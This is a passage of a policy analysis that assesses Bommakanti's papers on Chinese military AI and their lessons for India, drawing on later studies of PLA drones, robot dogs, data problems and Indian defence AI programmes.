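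Some requests did concern people as targets. For example, the PLA asked for software that could detect camouflaged personnel. But detecting a person is a different task from identifying them or deciding whether they are hostile, and Probasco and colleagues describe no request for a weapon that selects people by their faces.

### Do defensive systems threaten India?

Bommakanti expects China to automate defensive and offensive systems. He suggests that defensive systems, such as air and missile defences, "might not pose a significant threat" to India, Vietnam, Japan or the United States. He argues that India should worry instead about armed drones, long-range rockets, ballistic missiles and possibly underwater vehicles. He cites no source for this distinction.

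This rough order of priority makes some sense, since an interceptor cannot destroy an Indian city. But if Chinese batteries could stop most Indian aircraft and missiles, China could strike with less fear of retaliation. Bommakanti writes that the PLA prefers quick, cheap victories from long range, and good defences would make that approach more attractive. A long-range battery near the border could also hit aircraft over Indian territory.

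PLA doctrine also blurs the distinction between the two kinds of system. Wuthnow describes its concept of "system destruction warfare", in which the winner is the side that best preserves its own systems while destroying the enemy's. Protecting Chinese radars and networks is therefore as much a part of the concept as attacking enemy systems.

Takagi found that writers in the *PLA Daily* warned that automation could also make military operations move faster than political leaders can decide, and that a crisis might then escalate without anyone intending it. A defensive battery is a likely place for this to happen because it has so little time to react. If its software mistook an Indian patrol aircraft for an attacker, the battery could fire the first shot.

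### The obstacles Chinese experts name

Bommakanti lists talent, software, chips and technical standards among China's weaknesses in AI. Chinese military writers have since identified others. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. A group from a Tsinghua laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers somewhat overstated.

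Many of their complaints concern data, which Bommakanti discusses only briefly. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that personnel still record some military data on paper and seldom digitise it. Others said that the PLA keeps poor track of its data, so units and suppliers may not know what exists. Combat data are also hard to label. A program usually needs many correctly labelled pictures of tanks to learn what a tank looks like. Takagi found the same concern in the *PLA Daily*, which said that reconnaissance produces large amounts of unlabelled material and that an enemy's decoys and camouflage will make some of it false.

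Weak sensors and communications are a more direct threat to the faster OODA loop. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry association judged that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, and other authors worried that military links could not carry enough drone video for analysis in real time. Fusion software is of little use to a commander if the video arrives late. Some authors proposed making up for poor quality with very large numbers of sensors, though this would put more data on the same links.

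The writers in Bresnick's study also worried that officers would not trust a recommendation if nobody could explain how the system had reached it. They feared that an enemy could corrupt the training data, or use slightly altered inputs to make a neural network misidentify objects. These worries complicate Bommakanti's suggestion that China may test weapons with less human control than many other countries would accept. Several of the writers wanted restrictions or caution, although most still favoured developing the technology.

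Bresnick's articles are limited as evidence because their authors may not have known about secret programmes and wrote before the PLA began using DeepSeek's models. Better language models could help with badly organised records, but they would not give China combat experience.

The PLA is therefore pursuing AI while knowing a fair amount about what could go wrong. Takagi attributes this to the PLA's hope that AI will create new forms of war in which the old problems no longer matter, much as cars ended London's horse manure problem by replacing carriages. He is wary of that hope. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others argued that bombers could win wars on their own, but no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone.

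## What the paper means for India and how it was used

Bommakanti's main warning to India is that AI could "tilt the military balance decisively" towards China, at least along the disputed border, if the PLA integrates it well. He does not predict that China will manage this. He cites no source for the claim and does not compare Chinese and Indian forces along the border, so it is hard to say how much AI it would take to tilt the balance decisively. The claim follows a remark about AI-equipped ground combat vehicles, which he considers highly relevant to India's preparations for land war.

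The PLA prefers accurate, long-range strikes, and Bommakanti expects AI to make them more effective. He argues that India's older weapons would then do little to defend the country. He takes this point from the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which warned that American legacy systems could become "irrelevant to the defence of our people". Presumably he means that the PLA could destroy Indian tanks and guns from beyond their range, but he does not say so or name any Indian weapon that would become useless. His example of the converted T-59 tank suggests that old weapons can still be useful, and India could try similar conversions.

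The only unmanned system Bommakanti places near the border is the WZ, a drone that flies high and stays in the air for a long time. Such a drone helps China if it photographs Indian positions, whether or not it uses AI. Citing a 2019 article in *The Diplomat*, he writes that China had based the drone in Tibet and that it was active in 2017, when Indian and Chinese troops faced each other for more than two months at Doklam, near Bhutan. His 2023 paper describes the WZ-7 as active since 2018. Both statements could be true if the drone made early flights in 2017 and entered regular service later, but he does not explain the difference.

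Bommakanti also worries about Chinese submarines, which were visiting the Indian Ocean more often and had recently entered the Andaman Sea. He writes that Chinese naval vessels will "soon" have AI, again without citing a source. His other worry is Pakistan, which he names as one of the most important export markets for China's armed drones and surveillance technology.

### Chinese drones and robots opposite India

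Indian researchers have since published much more detail about the Western Theatre Command. *Chinese Military Drones and Appreciated Employment in Western Theatre Command*, which retired brigadier Narang (2025) wrote for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, lists 18 sites where observers have seen Chinese drones over the past four years. The list includes a factory airfield and two test bases, and some entries carry question marks. But it also shows WZ-7s at Damxung in Tibet and at Golmud, further north, so the kind of drone Bommakanti described is now well established in the region.

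Narang estimates that a standard PLA combined-arms brigade, which mixes tanks, infantry and artillery, has 600 to 700 drones. He estimates that the whole ground force needs 60,000 to 70,000, not counting expendable ones. But according to a Chinese article he quotes, which uses 2023 data, the armed forces had deployed only about 3,000. That would equip about five such brigades. So, at least for 2023, the estimate of 600 to 700 probably describes what the PLA wanted its brigades to have.

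AI is only part of the danger from these drones. According to Narang, Chinese companies increasingly offer simple AI chips for small drones. One setting lets the drone take off and attack a target on its own, while another helps a human operator fly through jamming, recognise a target and lock on to it. But the PLA has also shown drones that trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, which makes them very hard to jam and requires no AI.

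Some of Narang's numbers warrant caution. A Chinese blogger estimated from China's yearly output of motorcycles, mobile phones and small engines that its factories could make about 80,000 long-range attack drones a day. Narang accepts that this may be propaganda, takes one percent of the figure, and advises India to prepare for salvos of more than 800 drones. The one percent is arbitrary, and the result seems reasonable mainly because Russia has launched about 800 attack drones at Ukraine in a single day.

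In *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, Younten (2026) found robot dogs in all the major ground formations of the Western Theatre Command: the Tibet and Xinjiang military regions and the 76th and 77th Group Armies. In January 2025 a unit in Xinjiang used them to carry supplies past simulated damage to a road. In July, scouts at 5,300 metres used one alongside drones to reconnoitre a mock enemy barracks. In December a unit in Tibet had robot dogs scout, clear mines, fire weapons and deliver medical supplies in a single drill. Narang describes an exercise by the 76th Group Army in which each squad of nine soldiers had three robot dogs. One carried a thermal imager and a laser rangefinder, another carried a machine gun and a grenade launcher, and the squad kept the third in reserve.

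Younten also gives a good reason why the PLA would want such machines in Tibet. Many of its soldiers come from lowland China and suffer from altitude sickness, which does not affect robots. This supports Bommakanti's view that the PLA values unmanned systems partly because they spare its troops.

Younten concludes that the robots are "not experimental but doctrinal", which goes further than his evidence. He lists nine events, most involving a single unit, and all his primary sources are Chinese state media or official social media accounts. None of these sources gives the number of robots in a formation. He labels one entry as confirmation that several brigades of the 76th Group Army had received armed robots, but the entry describes plans. His source for a robot with an "acoustic weapon" is a Chinese headline about a large loudspeaker that plays the charge to soldiers.

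The robots are also limited by their batteries, which reportedly last less than five hours. Younten cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that many ordinary PLA units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems. It also found that the PLA stresses supporting human-controlled platforms over replacing human decisions. Younten advises India to jam the robots' control links, which would work best if people are still steering them.

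India is behind in this area, but by 2024 it had deployed about 100 robot dogs in high border areas for surveillance and carrying supplies, while China was showing armed ones. Younten knows of no agreement between the two countries on unmanned systems, and their October 2024 border patrol agreement does not mention them. If a fault or a hacked link caused a robot to fire on an Indian patrol, it could therefore start a crisis that neither side has rules for handling.

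### A short war with limited aims

In his September 2023 paper, *Beyond Cyber Fires and Ukraine*, Bommakanti argues that India should not take comfort from Russia's weak cyber campaign in Ukraine. Russia tried to seize Kyiv and defeat the whole country, while in a war with India, China would more likely take small pieces of territory on several fronts. Cyberattacks work best early in a war, before the defender has time to recover. Russia launched fewer of them after about five weeks, and he thinks a Chinese offensive of that length might be enough to secure limited gains.

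The PLA would probably first attack India's command and communications networks. It could jam NavIC, India's satellite navigation system, or feed it false data so that Indian missiles miss their targets without anyone knowing why. Artillery and missile strikes would follow, against targets located by drones, radars and satellites.

Bommakanti devotes only a few paragraphs of the paper to AI. He expects it to process more information in real time than people can, so that Chinese weapons receive targets sooner and Indian commanders have less time to respond. He cites Ukraine's use of AI to combine commercial satellite images with Western intelligence, and thinks China will copy it. He also writes that China had already deployed AI-enabled drone swarms for reconnaissance with special forces and armoured brigades. In such a swarm, the remaining drones take over the work of any that fail. But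 two years later, Narang judged that the key technologies for fully AI-enabled swarms were not yet mature. Bommakanti himself found little progress on high-altitude swarms after tests in 2017.

This role for AI is more modest than the one in the 2020 paper, and more convincing. In such a war, jamming, hacking and missiles would do most of the damage, so India could lose territory even if China's AI were mediocre. The events of 2020 support this view. By Bommakanti's account, the PLA turned a military exercise into an operation that occupied five areas claimed by India in eastern Ladakh, while India had cancelled its own exercises because of the pandemic. He attributes the PLA's success to surprise, disinformation and thousands of troops, not AI.

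Bommakanti's argument depends heavily on the war staying short. He says a long war would be bad for China, but India could choose to keep fighting after losing some ground. He also thinks India could not count on the kind of Western help that Ukraine received, which makes India's own ability to recover more important.

Bommakanti calls AI "a key weakness for India" and recommends investing in drone swarms and in aircraft like China's WZ drones. He also wants India to combine cyber, electronic and space warfare in one service modelled on China's Strategic Support Force. Xi dissolved that force seven months after the paper was published. Bommakanti sees centralised command as a possible Chinese weakness, but warns Indian planners not to rely on it.

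### His recommendations and India's record

In the 2020 paper, Bommakanti recommends that India invest in basic science, create a government-led AI organisation, support AI across government and private companies, and expand defence research. India has done a good deal in most of these areas, but some of that work predates the paper.

Bommakanti argues that India needs larger budgets for basic research to come anywhere near China in innovation. He notes that India had risen to 52nd place in the Global Innovation Index despite limited funding. More recently, Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, reports that India has about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and expects another 20,000 soon. China has hundreds of thousands and the United States has millions. Joshi, who also works at the Observer Research Foundation, cautions that smaller models can often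 do as well or better. More chips will help Indian engineers build models but will not replace the basic research Bommakanti asked for.

The government-led organisation was meant to raise awareness of AI across the economy. For the armed forces, Bommakanti wanted an equivalent of China's National Innovation Institute of Defence Technology. He does not mention that India already had two military AI bodies. According to Joshi, the government set up the Defence Artificial Intelligence Council and the Defence AI Project Agency in February 2019, a year before the paper appeared, after a task force reported in 2018. The omission makes India's efforts look smaller than they were, but his recommendation still has a point because neither body is a research institute.

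His third recommendation concerns companies as well as the state. Bommakanti thought failure had worse consequences in India than in China or the United States, and that this made Indian firms and officials avoid risk. He also warned that *jugaad*, the Indian habit of cheap improvisation, would not by itself make India a leader in AI. In 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products that state arms companies, private firms, universities and research organisations had developed together. They included unmanned vehicles, speech transcription and software that detects intruders in a network. Joshi does not say how many of them the armed forces now use, so the launch is better evidence of activity than of military strength.

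Private firms have also supplied weapons. In February 2023 the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, developed with help from the Bengaluru start-up NewSpace Research and Technologies. The swarm can reportedly strike at least 50 km inside enemy territory. The air force has ordered 200 AI-powered drones from another company, Veda Aeronautics. But the problem Bommakanti described remains. Joshi cites the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji, who blames slow adoption on the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a culture that avoids risk.

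The government has since moved towards Indian-made AI models. In October 2026 the Indian company Sarvam signed a five-year agreement to develop AI for the armed forces, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). The defence ministry's priorities include decision support, finding targets and combining sensor data, with people still overseeing operational decisions, according to Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Bommakanti expected AI to perform much the same tasks for Chinese commanders.

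The government may also ask the defence sector to prefer Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026). That would make India less dependent on foreign suppliers but could leave its forces with weaker software. Joshi already counts the quality of available AI among the Indian military's main problems.

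Bommakanti found that AI work was at an early stage in the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's main weapons laboratory. His main example was Muntra, an unmanned tracked vehicle with versions for surveillance, reconnaissance and finding mines. In October 2024 the head of the DRDO and the chief of defence staff launched a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. India told a United Nations committee about it in October 2026, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. The framework may keep unreliable systems out of service, but it does not increase research.

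Indian officers now say they have used AI in operations. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni credited AI tools with improving surveillance, intelligence and targeting during Operation Sindoor, India's campaign against Pakistan in May 2025. A case on the Chinese border is more relevant to Bommakanti's argument. In February 2026, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana said the army had used AI prediction tools in December 2022 to counter a Chinese attempt to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, near Tawang. Joshi writes that people had previously assumed the warning came from the United States. Rana was speaking at an event where the army was promoting its AI, so his account needs some caution. If it is right, though, AI has already helped India hold ground there. Bommakanti's claim about the military balance mostly leaves out the possibility that AI could help India in this way. AI that predicts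 an attack may be worth more to the defender, especially if the attacker depends on surprise.

### Selectivity, Japan and data

Bommakanti ends by advising India to decide first which weapons deserve investment in AI and which missions suit it, instead of trying to match everything China does. This is sensible for the weaker side, but he does not choose any weapons or missions himself. Six years later, Joshi gives similar advice. He calls competition with China in every area of AI unrealistic and favours asymmetric capabilities, which exploit an opponent's weaknesses without copying its strengths. The 2023 paper is more specific than either, though its advice to copy China's swarms and WZ drones is less selective.

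Bommakanti also suggests that India work with Japan, which he considers strong in AI because of its manufacturing and its long experience with robots. He does not say what the two countries should build together. Joshi also supports strategic partnerships but does not name Japan. A preference for Indian models would still allow joint research, but it would make it harder to buy finished systems from abroad.

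Bommakanti's last request is for better data and more openness. He accepts that governments keep military research secret but asks India to at least publish what it spends on basic civilian AI research. The government has announced a total of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion) for its national AI mission, but this does not meet his request because it does not show how much goes to basic research. The armed forces also have a data problem. Joshi writes that the army, navy and air force have not fully integrated, and that AI models cannot give a complete picture without data from all three. Sarvam's agreement would give all three access to the same models, which may help, but they would still have to share their data.

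### Citations and reception

It is hard to show that the paper influenced Indian policy or later research. Joshi's history of Indian military AI does not mention it, even though he works at the think tank that published it and reaches a similar conclusion about selectivity. Younten, who writes about the same threat on the same border, does not include it in his references. These two omissions do not show how often other writers have cited the paper, but they mean that later agreement with Bommakanti is not evidence of his influence, since anyone who compares Chinese and Indian spending or drones could reach the same view.

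The Indian studies also differ from Bommakanti's in emphasis. Narang gives more attention to what the PLA has not yet achieved with its unmanned weapons. He notes that it has never tested them in battle and reports that Russian drone suppliers consider Chinese models not hardened enough for combat. He nevertheless thinks the gap with India is still widening, partly because of China's industrial capacity. He cites a figure that China has more than 70 percent of the world's capacity to make first-person-view drones, the small, cheap kind that a pilot flies using an onboard camera. The PLA may therefore be able to fill its shortage of drones faster than India can prepare for them.
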